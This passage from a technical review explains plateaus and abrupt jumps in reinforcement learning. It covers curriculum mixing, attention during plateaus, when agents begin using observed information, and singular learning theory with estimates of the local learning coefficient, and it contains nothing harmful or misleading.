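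Three more elaborate methods also failed. One scores each step by continuing from it several times and counting the successes, but every continuation failed too. Another encourages varied answers in the hope that one will be right. The third uses a second model to judge whether a step helps. Prakash and Buvanesh tried judges that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard problems. These judges gave a nonzero signal on roughly half the steps or more, but the trained model often ended up repeating characters. Frequent feedback was therefore not enough, as in the chain task.

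Mixing in easier problems worked, but only if they were the right ones:

| Easier problems mixed in | Result on the hard problems |
|---|---|
| None | No success |
| 2 branches of 5 points | No success |
| 5 branches of 2 points | No success |
| 5 branches of 5 points | Learned |
| All three easier kinds | Learned |

In the two failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Its written reasoning suggests why it failed on the hard half. After training on problems with two branches, it often explored only two branches before choosing an answer. When the branches had two points, it could look up the answer directly, so it never learned to turn back from a dead end. As with the puzzles in DELTA, an easier problem helped only when the model learned behaviour from it that the hard problem also needed.

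The judge that solved about 65% of the hard problems had trained only on networks with five branches of five points. It had therefore learned most of what the hard task required without receiving any reward from that task. A model in a mixed run could likewise go from no successes to many on the hard problems once it had learned enough from the easier half. This is strong evidence that training on easy problems can prepare a model for a jump. However, it comes from one model and one kind of puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh did not vary the gap in difficulty systematically enough to test how it affects plateau length.

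### Mixed results on ordinary problem sets

Results on mathematics and programming problems are less consistent. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) compares training on medium problems throughout with a schedule that moves to harder ones as the model improves. Across three random seeds, moving to moderately harder problems gave better test results, but moving to even harder ones did not bring steady gains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on easy and medium mathematics problems worked better than training on the full set, which also included hard ones. Both results fit the idea that a model learns most from problems just beyond its current ability.

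*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) found that training only on hard problems was much slower, and that training on medium problems gave better results on medium and hard tests than training on easy ones. But mixing difficulties sometimes reduced the gains, which the paper attributes to interference between tasks. Such interference cannot happen in Huang and colleagues' model, because every length needs the same attention rule.

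Other results cast more doubt on whether easy problems help with hard ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models improved mainly on problems that were already easy for them, and gained little on hard problems even when training concentrated on those. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) argues that easy-to-hard schedules do well on hard problems mostly because the hard problems come last. Hard-to-easy schedules preserved performance on easy problems, and neither order made up for kinds of problems missing from training.

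This last result challenges the relay effect less than it appears to, because Huang and colleagues' theorems concern which lengths are in the data, all present at once, and not the order in which the model is trained on them. The finding that hard problems hardly improve is a bigger challenge. The theory can explain it by treating the gap as too large, but this flexibility is a weakness. Outside artificial tasks, there is no measure of difficulty like the number of steps, so any failure to improve can be attributed to a large gap after the fact. A stricter test would be to estimate the gaps before training, perhaps from how well practice on one set of problems transfers to the next, and then predict which problems will have the longest plateaus.

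### Attention during a plateau

The best direct measurements of hidden progress in attention come from supervised learning. Gopalani and Hu trained a network to add neighbouring numbers, so they knew which two inputs each answer depended on. They calculated the share of attention on those inputs, using absolute values because attention could be negative in their network. The share began rising during the plateau and increased gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over training.

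To test whether attention was slowing learning, they gave a new network the attention layer and input representations from a trained network, then trained the rest from scratch. The plateau disappeared. When they instead gave it the trained layers that process the attended information, the plateau remained. This supports Huang and colleagues' decision to freeze the single-step skill and study attention, because the ability to combine inputs helped little until the network had learned which ones to combine.

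The network also did several distinctive things during the plateau:

- It learned a partial solution. The first answer in each sequence is just a copy of the first input, and the network got this right early while it failed on the sums.
- It repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its answers were the same as the next one.
- Its internal states became nearly parallel. The average cosine similarity between the states at different positions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rose to about 0.95.

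Poor attention contributed to these symptoms. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the relevant inputs by ten from the start, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. When they reduced that attention, the repetition lasted longer. The form of repetition depended on the task. In a task where neighbouring answers could never be equal, the network still used only a few different numbers.

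Large language models show similar signs very early in pretraining. In several Pythia models, the similarity between hidden states rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600. A model that starts reinforcement learning after pretraining is therefore long past this stage, so repetition and parallel states may be poor warning signs of a plateau. Gopalani and Hu did not test for either in reinforcement learning.

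The evidence from reinforcement learning is more limited. Huang and colleagues found that attention settled on the right instructions when REINFORCE succeeded on short problems, but not when it failed on long ones. In their mixed runs, the model solves the short problems but fails the long ones, which resembles a partial solution. Gopalani and Hu tested whether strengthening or weakening attention during a plateau in supervised training made the jump come earlier or later. Huang and colleagues did not run a similar test in reinforcement learning.

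*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard problems that stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable. Until then, their rewards are all zero, so they cannot show which problems are close to being solved. The paper proposes recording when the model first solves each problem, which shows when the jump happened but not what led to it.

Researchers can look for that preparation by saving several checkpoints from a plateau in a mixed run and training each on the hard problems alone. If the later checkpoints improve sooner, the plateau contained useful progress. Researchers can also remove the easy problems halfway through the plateau and use their training time for the hard ones. The extra attempts should bring the jump forward if the delay is only due to the rarity of successes on the hard problems. But if the easy problems are still improving a shared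 skill, removing them should delay or prevent the jump.

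## When an agent starts to act on new information

An agent can observe something useful throughout training without acting on it. The gridworld mouse, for example, always observes where the cheese is, but heads straight for it only after its last plateau. Performance can jump when the agent's actions start to depend on such an observation, even if the agent had already tried every action many times.

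### Available, represented and used

Information is *available* to an agent if the agent's observations contain it, or would if the agent went to look. The agent's network *represents* the information if a researcher can read it from the network's internal activity. The agent *uses* the information if its actions depend on it.

A researcher can test whether an agent uses a piece of information by changing it in the observation and checking whether the agent's action probabilities change. Suppose a light shows which of two doors hides a reward. The researcher takes a saved checkpoint, records the probability of each action with the light on the left, then moves the light to the right and records the probabilities again. If they stay the same, the agent is not using the light in that situation. Repeating the test at every checkpoint shows when the agent starts using the light. A similar-sized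 change to an irrelevant part of the observation is a useful control, because a network may react to any unusual input.

A probe can't replace this test, as the Hex-playing agent illustrated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same argument. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed a property from a network's internal representation and measured how its behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. Probe accuracy did not predict how much removing the property changed the network's behaviour.

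A model can represent the best action internally and still often choose another. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested three language models on a grid-navigation task and a simulated online shop. In the grid, the smallest model chose the best move in 41.4% of situations, while a linear probe of its internal activity identified the best move in 97.9%. Across the three models, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34–58% of grid situations and 40–44% of shop situations. Shifting the activity along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Shifting it along a different direction, estimated from how the activity varied with the value of the options, had more effect. Luo and colleagues did not follow the models through reinforcement learning, so their results do not show whether models start using such information suddenly.

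Information can also affect actions without being stored inside the network. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues trained agents to watch two flashes on a screen and then wait for as long as the gap between them. An agent with internal memory developed a timer, with activity that rose between the flashes and fell during the wait. An agent without memory also learned the task, though less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path, so where it was looking indicated how much time had passed. Searching the network for a stored timer would not reveal this strategy, but moving the agent's gaze partway through a trial should disrupt it.

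### A plateau with every action explored

A simple example shows how an agent can start using information late even when exploration is complete. The agent sees a cue c, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and chooses between two actions. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the first action when c is +1 or the second when c is −1, and 0 otherwise.

One weight, v, reads the cue and produces an internal signal cv. A second weight, u, acts on the signal, so the probability of the first action is σ(ucv), where σ is the logistic function. For either cue, the expected return is

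J = σ(uv)

Gradient ascent changes the weights at these rates:

du/dt = J(1 − J) · v,  dv/dt = J(1 − J) · u

If both weights start at 0.01, the agent chooses each action about half the time and succeeds in half its attempts. Learning starts very slowly, even though the agent has nothing left to explore and nearly every group of attempts provides a learning signal.

| Time | Each weight | Return | Change in the first action's probability when the cue flips |
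|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.005 points |
| 8 | 0.074 | 0.501 | 0.3 points |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.510 | 2 points |
| 15.7 | 0.50 | 0.562 | 12 points |
| 21.5 | 1.48 | 0.900 | 80 points |

The return takes about 15.7 time units to go from 0.500 to 0.562 and only 5.8 more to reach 0.9. Improving either weight, u or v, has almost no effect on the return while the other is close to zero. During the initial flat stretch, both weights grow by the same proportion in each unit of time, so the agent makes steady progress that the return barely reflects. In this noiseless example, a probe could read the cue from the internal signal at any time, even long before the agent makes much use of it.

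If v starts at 1 instead, the return reaches 0.562 after about one unit and 0.9 in under six. Starting the agent with one of the two skills therefore removes the plateau. If both weights start at exactly zero, neither ever changes.

This delay depends only weakly on the starting point, as in Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks, unlike the wait for a rare success. Halving both starting weights adds only 2.8 units. Supervised training cuts the time to reach 0.562 from 15.7 units to about 8, a smaller improvement than when success is rare.

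### Speakers and listeners

When two agents learn to communicate, the reading and acting skills belong to separate networks. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) describes the resulting deadlock. The listener gains nothing by paying attention while the speaker sends random messages, and the speaker's choice of message doesn't affect the reward as long as the listener acts at random.

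Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) tested ways to break the deadlock in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. The speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 messages. The listener saw the message and a second digit, and had to give the sum of the two digits. Both received a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A listener that ignores the messages can still be right 10% of the time, so success was not especially rare.

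The agents trained with REINFORCE in 50 runs per condition. Without additional training terms, they never learned to communicate. Adding a term that encouraged the speaker to send different messages for different digits led to success in 98% of runs. A term that encouraged the listener to respond differently to different messages worked in 88% of runs, and using both terms worked in all of them.

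Neither term told the agents what any message should mean. Helping one agent use the channel gave the other a reason to learn. Eccles and colleagues checked this by calculating how much each agent could gain from better communication while its partner stayed the same. When they helped the listener, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed, and helping the speaker reversed the order. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that an agent's lack of skill can delay its partner's use of information.

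The starting point can be harder to leave than in the cue example, where any two small positive weights eventually grow. Eccles and colleagues point out that a listener with one clearly best action should ignore messages that are only slightly informative. An entropy bonus makes the starting point even harder to leave by pushing the speaker back toward random messages.

They also tested directly whether an agent used the messages it received. In their game, one agent (the finder) could find treasure but not reach it, and the other (the collector) could reach it but not easily find it. In the trained pair with the median reward, they replaced the finder's messages with a single fixed message that usually indicated a particular tunnel. The collector then reached that tunnel after 36 frames on average, compared with 101 normally.

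### A cue that becomes useful partway through

The useful information was there from the start in those experiments, but Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, studied a cue that became useful only after their subjects had learned another strategy. Ninety-nine people watched coloured dots move across a screen and pressed one of two keys. At first, only the direction of motion showed which key was right. Later, without any announcement, the colour did too.

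Before colour became useful, people were right about 60% of the time on the hardest trials, where motion was difficult to see. After the change, 49 of the 99 people improved faster than anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful. These 49 switched to using colour after 130 trials on average, but the delay varied widely. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the 50 trials before the switch to 83% in the 50 after.

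The researchers then trained 99 tiny networks on a version of the task. Each network multiplied the colour signal by a weight and a gate, much like v and u in the cue example, and did the same for motion. The training penalised large gates, which pushed the colour gate toward zero while colour was useless. Random noise in the updates still changed the weights. When colour became useful, 46 of the networks switched to it suddenly.

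When the colour cue became useful, the networks that later switched to using it already had larger colour weights than the others, averaging 1.2 compared with 0.4. This didn't show in their behaviour because their colour gates were almost closed. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge", although the weights had grown through noise rather than because the networks had learned that colour mattered.

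The update rule shows why the weight matters. The gate for colour grows only if

(colour signal) × (colour weight) × (error in the output) > strength of the penalty

With the paper's average colour signal of 0.22 and penalty of 0.07, an error of 0.5 requires a colour weight above about 0.64, which is between the two groups' averages. When the researchers gave a new set of networks the larger starting weights, the share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. No networks switched without noise, and all of them switched when there was enough of it.

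These networks learned from the correct answer on each trial rather than by reinforcement learning, so they show that a network can suddenly start using new information without any problem of reward or exploration. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary agents, because the range of delays depended on the type of penalty. Networks with a different penalty, or none, all began to use colour, and did so sooner.

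### Learning to use memory

When a task requires memory, an agent has to store an observation before it can act on it later. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) gave agents a small external memory and extra actions for writing to it. In one task, the agent has to reach a cookie, but an invisible force usually pulls it down when it tries to move up. Pressing a button turns the force off. One bit of memory is enough to record whether the agent has pressed the button.

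The agents could not reliably learn to use that bit. An agent could record that the force was off before it had pressed the button, and then act on this false record. Toro Icarte and colleagues had more success with a memory that could store only observations the agent had made. In two other tasks, every run with a three-observation memory of this kind reached a good policy, while about half the runs with an LSTM, a standard network with learned internal memory, ended with a poor one.

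Limiting the memory makes the writing skill easier to learn, so these results fit the missing-partner account. Similarly, in *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (2021), agents that had to learn how to update their memory trained very poorly from a random start, while agents with a fixed record of their most recent actions and rewards did much better. But restricting the memory also leaves fewer policies to search, so neither comparison isolates the missing partner as the cause.

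Sometimes the agent has to find the information first. In a maze from *A learning gap between neuroscience and reinforcement learning* (2021), the reward is in the left or right branch, and a clue in the lower branch shows which. The leading reinforcement learning algorithms tested on the maze failed to solve it. Visiting the clue helps only if the agent then acts on what it saw. Until the agent learns to do that, the detour only delays the reward, so training with discounting discourages it from looking.

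Performance also depends on how long the network can hold a memory. If a network keeps a fraction a of a stored signal at each step, a²⁰ of the signal remains after 20 steps. That is about 1% at a = 0.8, 36% at 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. A steady improvement in retention can therefore produce a late, steep rise in performance, as in the earlier 20-step task.

Studies of recurrent networks, which carry activity from one step to the next, describe a related mechanism. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) finds that abrupt improvements on a delayed-addition task depend on *slow points*, patterns of activity that change slowly enough to hold a memory. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) explains mathematically how activity can linger near a point where a stable state is about to form. It also predicts that the highest safe learning rate falls as the memory has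 to last longer. Above that rate, the network can give wrong outputs with high confidence and enter a region where gradients vanish. Both papers study how networks come to hold a memory, but neither studies how agents learn to act on it.

Few reinforcement learning papers directly measure when an agent starts using its memory, but comparing agents with and without memory gives indirect evidence. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), agents with a new kind of summary memory reached the target score on a task called Key-to-Door after 4.4 to 5.2 million steps, depending on the random seed. Agents with other types of memory needed at most 3.6 million. A version of the new agent without its memory never reached the target, so the full agent was probably using its memory by the time it did, and may have started well before then.

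An agent's score alone does not show whether it has become better at using information. In *MEM1* (2025), a language-model agent's reward grew more slowly after about step 150, then rose more sharply after step 200, when the agent began to make more valid searches. More searching makes more information available, so the faster improvement could come from finding better information, using it better, or both.

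### The key and the hammer

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how reinforcement learning changes the use of evidence. In its text game, an agent must open a locked chest with one of two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces only the word "nothing", so the agent cannot tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or the world has changed.

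Suppose 5% of chests are changed. After k failures with the key, the probability that this chest is one of them is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

An ideal agent's belief π therefore rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the agent wins with probability π if it uses the hammer and 0.8(1 − π) if it uses the key, so the hammer is better once π exceeds about 0.44. This happens after the second failure, when the hammer's chance of success is 57% and the key's is 35%, compared with 21% and 63% after the first.

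The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The games covered nine test rules like the one for the chest, and 30 others. The player in these games did not always choose the better tool. It switched with a probability equal to its belief, so after two failures it picked the hammer 57% of the time. The models learned to hedge in the same way. GRPO then made them more decisive:

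| Share of chests that change | Failures so far | Ideal belief | Hammer chosen before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

This is a clean test of information use, because the researchers changed only the number of failures in the history and measured which tool the models chose. Reinforcement learning moved each choice toward the option with the higher chance of success, rather than favouring the key, which earns most of the rewards. The trained models no longer matched the ideal belief, but they closed 74–95% of the gap between the original models' reward and the best possible reward.

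The result was different when the training games rarely showed a timely switch. The researchers replaced most of the games with ones in which the player kept trying the key until it had failed four times. In the original models' training data, the player now chose the hammer after two failures in anywhere from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning even reduced the small probability that the model gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

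These models probably still represented the number of failures, because they had to distinguish three failures from four to predict when the player would switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not look inside the networks to check.

Across all 210 runs with rare switching, 138 learned none of the nine test rules, 53 learned all nine and 19 learned some. Most runs learned all or none, probably because all nine rules need the same skill, trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The DELTA puzzles that all required one missing skill also improved together.

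The split between runs does not by itself show a sudden jump, because the successful runs could have improved gradually. The researchers compared each model before and after training, and counted a rule as learned if its switching probability had risen by more than five percentage points.

### Counting successful groups

What separated the successful runs from the others was largely the number of groups in which the model could see a timely switch succeed. A group teaches the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. Let q be the original model's chance of such a win on a given problem, N the number of attempts per group, and r the number of times the problem appears. The expected number of successful groups is the sum, over all problems, of

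r × [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]

The researchers calculated this number before reinforcement learning began. A run took off, meaning that it learned more than half of the nine rules, about half the time when the expected number was 35. The chance was about 10% with 10 successful groups and 90% with 80. A curve fitted to 400 runs gives the chance of take-off with D expected successful groups as roughly

1 − exp(−(D / 45)^1.5)

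If each successful group had the same independent chance of setting off the improvement, the exponent would be 1. An exponent of 1.5 suggests that successes build on one another.

The count explains why larger groups often did worse with the same total number of attempts. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 256 has 400 groups, and if 5% of chests are changed, only about 20 of those groups can contain a successful switch. Of 10 such runs, 1 took off, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of 4. All 10 runs took off when the same 400 problems were shown eight times each, which also used eight times as many attempts.

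Repeating problems helped even when the total number of groups stayed the same. Out of 10 runs, 6 took off when each problem was shown once or 4 times, 8 when it was shown 8 times, and all 10 when it was shown 32 or 64 times. The prediction from the count was about 6 in every case, because it uses the original model's success probability, but practice on a problem raises the model's chance of solving it before it appears again. The gain also carried over to new problems, so the models were not just memorising answers.

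More training also helped runs take off. At a rate of one timely switch in 232 decisions, no run took off with the usual budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times that budget, almost exactly the 15.1 expected from the count. Splitting a fixed budget into separate runs reduced the number of seeds with at least one take-off, from 9 of 10 with one run to 7 with two, 5 with four and 3 with eight. Restarting discards early progress, so this drop is further evidence that something useful accumulates before take-off.

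The researchers repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the training recipe. Counting successful groups always predicted take-off better than counting attempts or distinct problems, but the number needed varied. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model, or dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, required about one and a half times as many. Varying model size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference.

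The figure of 35 is therefore not a general constant. The fitted relationship also failed to predict results for lower learning rates or model sizes outside the range used to fit it. All the runs used GRPO and artificial games. To get the count, researchers need to know which action is right and how often the original model succeeds with it, and for most real tasks they know neither.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tested OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained language model. After one failure, its final version switched tools 95% of the time when its prior preference for the usual tool was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong. But it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they could not run the reinforcement learning experiment on it.

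### A video model that stops responding to the order of events

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent use less information. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a GRPO-style method to answer questions about videos. To test whether the model used the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and counted how often its answer stayed the same. Each test question had five possible answers and came from a different set than the training questions.

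For roughly the first 16 training steps, 75–78% of answers stayed the same after the shuffle. That share then rose to about 91%, mostly between steps 16 and 24, with nearly the same timing for two random seeds. The agent thus suddenly began to use the information less, but the change is smaller than the paper's title suggests because shuffling changed only about a quarter of the answers at the start.

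The test also doesn't rule out that the model had simply become more confident. Reinforcement learning often has this effect, and confident answers are less likely to change after any disturbance to the input. Shuffling an irrelevant part of the input would show whether the model had become less sensitive to the order of events in particular. The test also cannot show whether the model ignored the content of individual frames, because the shuffle left that content intact.

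Xu then added a penalty whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. The share of unchanged answers settled at 48% with a penalty of 2. With a penalty of 1, it rose to 89% before settling at 67%. Fifty steps of this penalty reduced the share to 60% when they began before the jump, but left it between 78% and 88% when they began well afterward.

Accuracy fell from 82% to 61% with one penalty and to 55% with the other. Xu attributes most of this fall to the loss of correct answers that had not depended on watching the video. The reward could also explain some of it. A correct, properly formatted answer normally earned 1, but a penalty of 1 reduced this to 0 if the answer stayed the same when the video was shuffled. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, so the model earned more by being wrong on questions that did not depend on the order of events.

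The experiments cover one model and one kind of penalty. They show that the timing of an intervention can matter, but not that the same window exists in other models.

### What sets the time of onset

The evidence supports three possible accounts of when an agent begins to use information, and they predict different effects of changing the training.

| Account | Use begins when | Change that should bring it forward |
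|---|---|---|
| Pay-off | Using the information earns enough more than the current strategy | A more reliable cue, or a less rewarding old strategy |
| Frequency of success | The agent has seen the informed action succeed often enough | More attempts, repeated problems or examples of the action |
| Missing partner skill | Reading, storing and acting are each good enough to make the others useful | Training or supplying one of these skills |

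Reward alone can't explain the key-and-hammer results. After two failures, the hammer had the same advantage over the key in every rare-switching condition, yet some runs learned to use it and others did not. The difference in reward determined which way the model's choices shifted, but whether a rare choice became common depended largely on the number of successful groups.

Frequency of success can't explain the flat stretch in the cue example, where half the attempts succeed from the start. It also fits poorly with a control experiment by Löwe and colleagues, in which many people still switched to the colour cue when instructions replaced feedback on their answers. But people may have had other reasons to switch, since judging colour was easier than judging motion and those who switched responded faster.

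These explanations can overlap. In the two-weight example, a missing partner skill causes the plateau, but if the cue is right only 75% of the time, the benefit of using it halves and the weights take twice as long to grow. Supplying a missing skill can also make success more frequent, so an experiment that only adds the skill cannot show which effect mattered.

A better test would start with two checkpoints that have the same success rate on the same problems, but give only one extra training in reading the cue. If that checkpoint improves much sooner with the same rewards and number of attempts, the missing skill was holding the other back. If the two improve together, and both improve sooner with more attempts, rare success is the more likely cause of the plateau. Changing the cue at every checkpoint would show whether the improvement came from using it.

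## From simple policies to complex ones

The gridworld mouse learned to head for the corner long before it learned to head for the cheese. Elliott and colleagues explain this order by extending *singular learning theory* from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. The theory is Watanabe's mathematical account of how Bayesian learners choose among the solutions a neural network can represent. In their extension, a simple policy can be more probable than a complex one until the learner has seen enough episodes, even if the complex policy has lower regret. The complex policy then quickly becomes more probable, and regret drops.

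### A probability for every policy

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It spreads probability over all possible settings and shifts that probability as data arrive. The *prior* φ(w) gives the probability of each parameter setting w before any data. After n episodes, the *posterior* is

p(w) ∝ φ(w) · e^(−n·Gₙ(w))

where Gₙ(w) is the regret of the policy with parameters w, estimated from those n episodes. Standard Bayesian statistics would use the probability of the data here, but rewards don't supply one. Elliott and colleagues therefore borrow a rule from control theory, that probability falls exponentially with cost. Episodes from older policies count too, after the usual correction for how likely the policy w was to produce them.

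If two parameter settings differ in regret by 0.01, the probability of the better one relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 episodes and about 22,000 after 1,000. Between two individual settings, the one with lower regret always becomes more probable eventually. But many settings produce nearly the same behaviour, and the probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all those settings. A worse policy can therefore remain more probable for a long time if vastly more settings produce it.

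### Complexity as a shrinking volume

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC), written λ, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose regret exceeds the trained network's by at most ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If λ is small, much of the neighbourhood stays within even a strict tolerance.

Suppose only one parameter w matters and the extra regret is w². The acceptable values then lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = ½. If the extra regret is w⁴, the range is wider for small ε and λ = ¼. With two parameters and extra regret w₁² + w₂², the acceptable values form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the second parameter has no effect, λ is ½ again, so unused parameters don't add to the complexity.

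In a *regular* model, every parameter has its own distinct effect, and the LLC (λ) is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are *singular*, meaning that many changes to their parameters cancel out or do nothing. The mouse's network has about 200,000 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have an LLC of about 100,000. Elliott and colleagues' estimates average between 28 and 329, depending on the policy.

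### The critical amount of data

The total weight of a region of parameter space is the integral of φ(w) · e^(−n·Gₙ(w)) over it. Let G be the lowest regret in the region. Settings within about 1/n of that regret contribute about e^(−nG) each, and worse ones contribute little. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, so the region's weight is roughly e^(−nG) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the *free energy*:

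F ≈ nG + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. The regret term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with log n, so low regret eventually matters more than low complexity.

Now compare a simple policy with a complex one whose regret is lower by δG and whose LLC is higher by δλ. Their free energies are equal when n·δG = δλ · log n, so the critical amount of data n* satisfies

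n* / log n* = δλ / δG

When δλ = 20, n* is about 1,460 episodes for a regret gap of 0.1 and about 19,800 for a gap of 0.01. The table shows the first case.

| Episodes | Advantage from lower regret | Penalty for complexity | Probability of the complex policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 138.2 | Practically 0 |
| 1,400 | 140 | 144.9 | 0.8% |
| 1,457 | 145.7 | 145.7 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 146.3 | 98% |
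| 1,600 | 160 | 147.6 | Over 99.99% |

The posterior moves almost entirely from one policy to the other between 1,400 and 1,500 episodes, although both terms change smoothly. This is a Bayesian phase transition. The calculation leaves out smaller terms, including the prior, but these often have little effect. For example, if the prior favoured the simple policy by a further factor of 1,000, the switch would come only about 80 episodes later.

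With three policies, the theory also predicts when a learner will skip the middle one. The middle policy overtakes the simple one when n/log n reaches the ratio δλ/δG for the first step, and the complex policy overtakes the middle one when n/log n reaches the ratio for the second step. If the second ratio is smaller than the first, the middle policy never has the lowest free energy, and the posterior shifts directly from the simple policy to the complex one.

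### The mouse's three policies

Elliott and colleagues varied the discount factor γ and the share α of episodes in which the program puts the cheese in a random cell instead of the top-left corner. They trained 14 or 15 networks for each of twelve combinations, using REINFORCE without a baseline, so the algorithm did not subtract an average from the return. Each update used 9,600 copies of the environment in parallel, and a full run took 8,138 updates.

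For the LLC measurements, Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. They chose these settings because the largest share of runs showed two transitions there. Of the 25 runs, 23 passed through all three main policies. The regrets in the table are calculated from the task's rules for a mouse that follows each policy exactly. The LLCs are the researchers' estimates.

| Policy | Regret | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
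|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". A few runs also passed through a fourth policy, which was optimal only when the mouse started on one side of the cheese.

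The settings changed both the timing and the order. The switch from random movement to the corner policy came later when γ was closer to 1, and the following formula predicted its timing to within about 9%:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, the networks never adopted the corner policy and went directly from random movement to finding the cheese. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped the corner policy.

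Free energy could also explain the slow fall in complexity during the last phase, because among solutions with equal regret, the one with the smallest λ always has the lowest free energy. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes growing evidence from other networks that ordinary training also moves toward simpler solutions with similar error. The overall size of the mouse network's weights rose throughout training, so the LLC was not just tracking weight size.

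### How to estimate the LLC

Researchers rarely know the exact LLC. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that deriving it is hard even for deep linear networks. Researchers usually estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk that starts at a saved checkpoint. Each step combines a small move toward lower regret, a pull back toward the checkpoint and random noise.

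The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average regret during the walk − regret at the checkpoint)

where nβ is a setting that controls how strongly the walk avoids regret. The formula works because a region's weight shrinks as n^(−λ), which makes the average extra regret λ/n. Multiplying by n recovers λ.

Elliott and colleagues set nβ to 1,000 and ran five walks of 6,000 steps from each checkpoint, which took about five GPU-hours. They used one more walk than is standard because the estimates vary more in reinforcement learning. The settings have to avoid three problems. The walk may find better policies than the checkpoint, which means it is training the network. It may move so far from the checkpoint that the policy is no better than an arbitrary one. Or it may stay so close that noise hides the change in regret.

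Other work gives some reason to trust the method. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which introduced this estimator, compared its results with known values for deep linear networks of very different sizes. The right step size varied between networks, and even between neighbourhoods of the same network, so a poor choice could spoil an estimate. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that the SGLD shortcut is not guaranteed to be unbiased, but reports that it agreed with a slower standard sampler on a small network. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tried a range of settings before choosing one, and discarded the first 2,500 of each walk's 4,000 steps to let it settle.

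The size of the mouse results is a harder problem. An estimate of 328.7 with nβ = 1,000 means that regret during the walk averaged about 0.33 above the checkpoint's. That is nearly the regret of the corner policy, so the walk went well beyond networks that reliably find the cheese. The definition of λ concerns tiny increases in regret, but this estimate describes a much wider neighbourhood.

Regret also has a ceiling, so a poor policy has less room to get worse than a good one. This alone could produce opposing staircases. If the noise reduced every network to the same poor level, the estimated LLC would rise whenever regret fell, whatever the complexity of the policy. As a rough check, adding the extra regret to each policy's own regret gives totals of about 0.54, 0.50 and 0.33, so the noise did not bring all three to the same level. But the first two are close, so the ceiling might explain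 much of the first rise in the estimated LLC.

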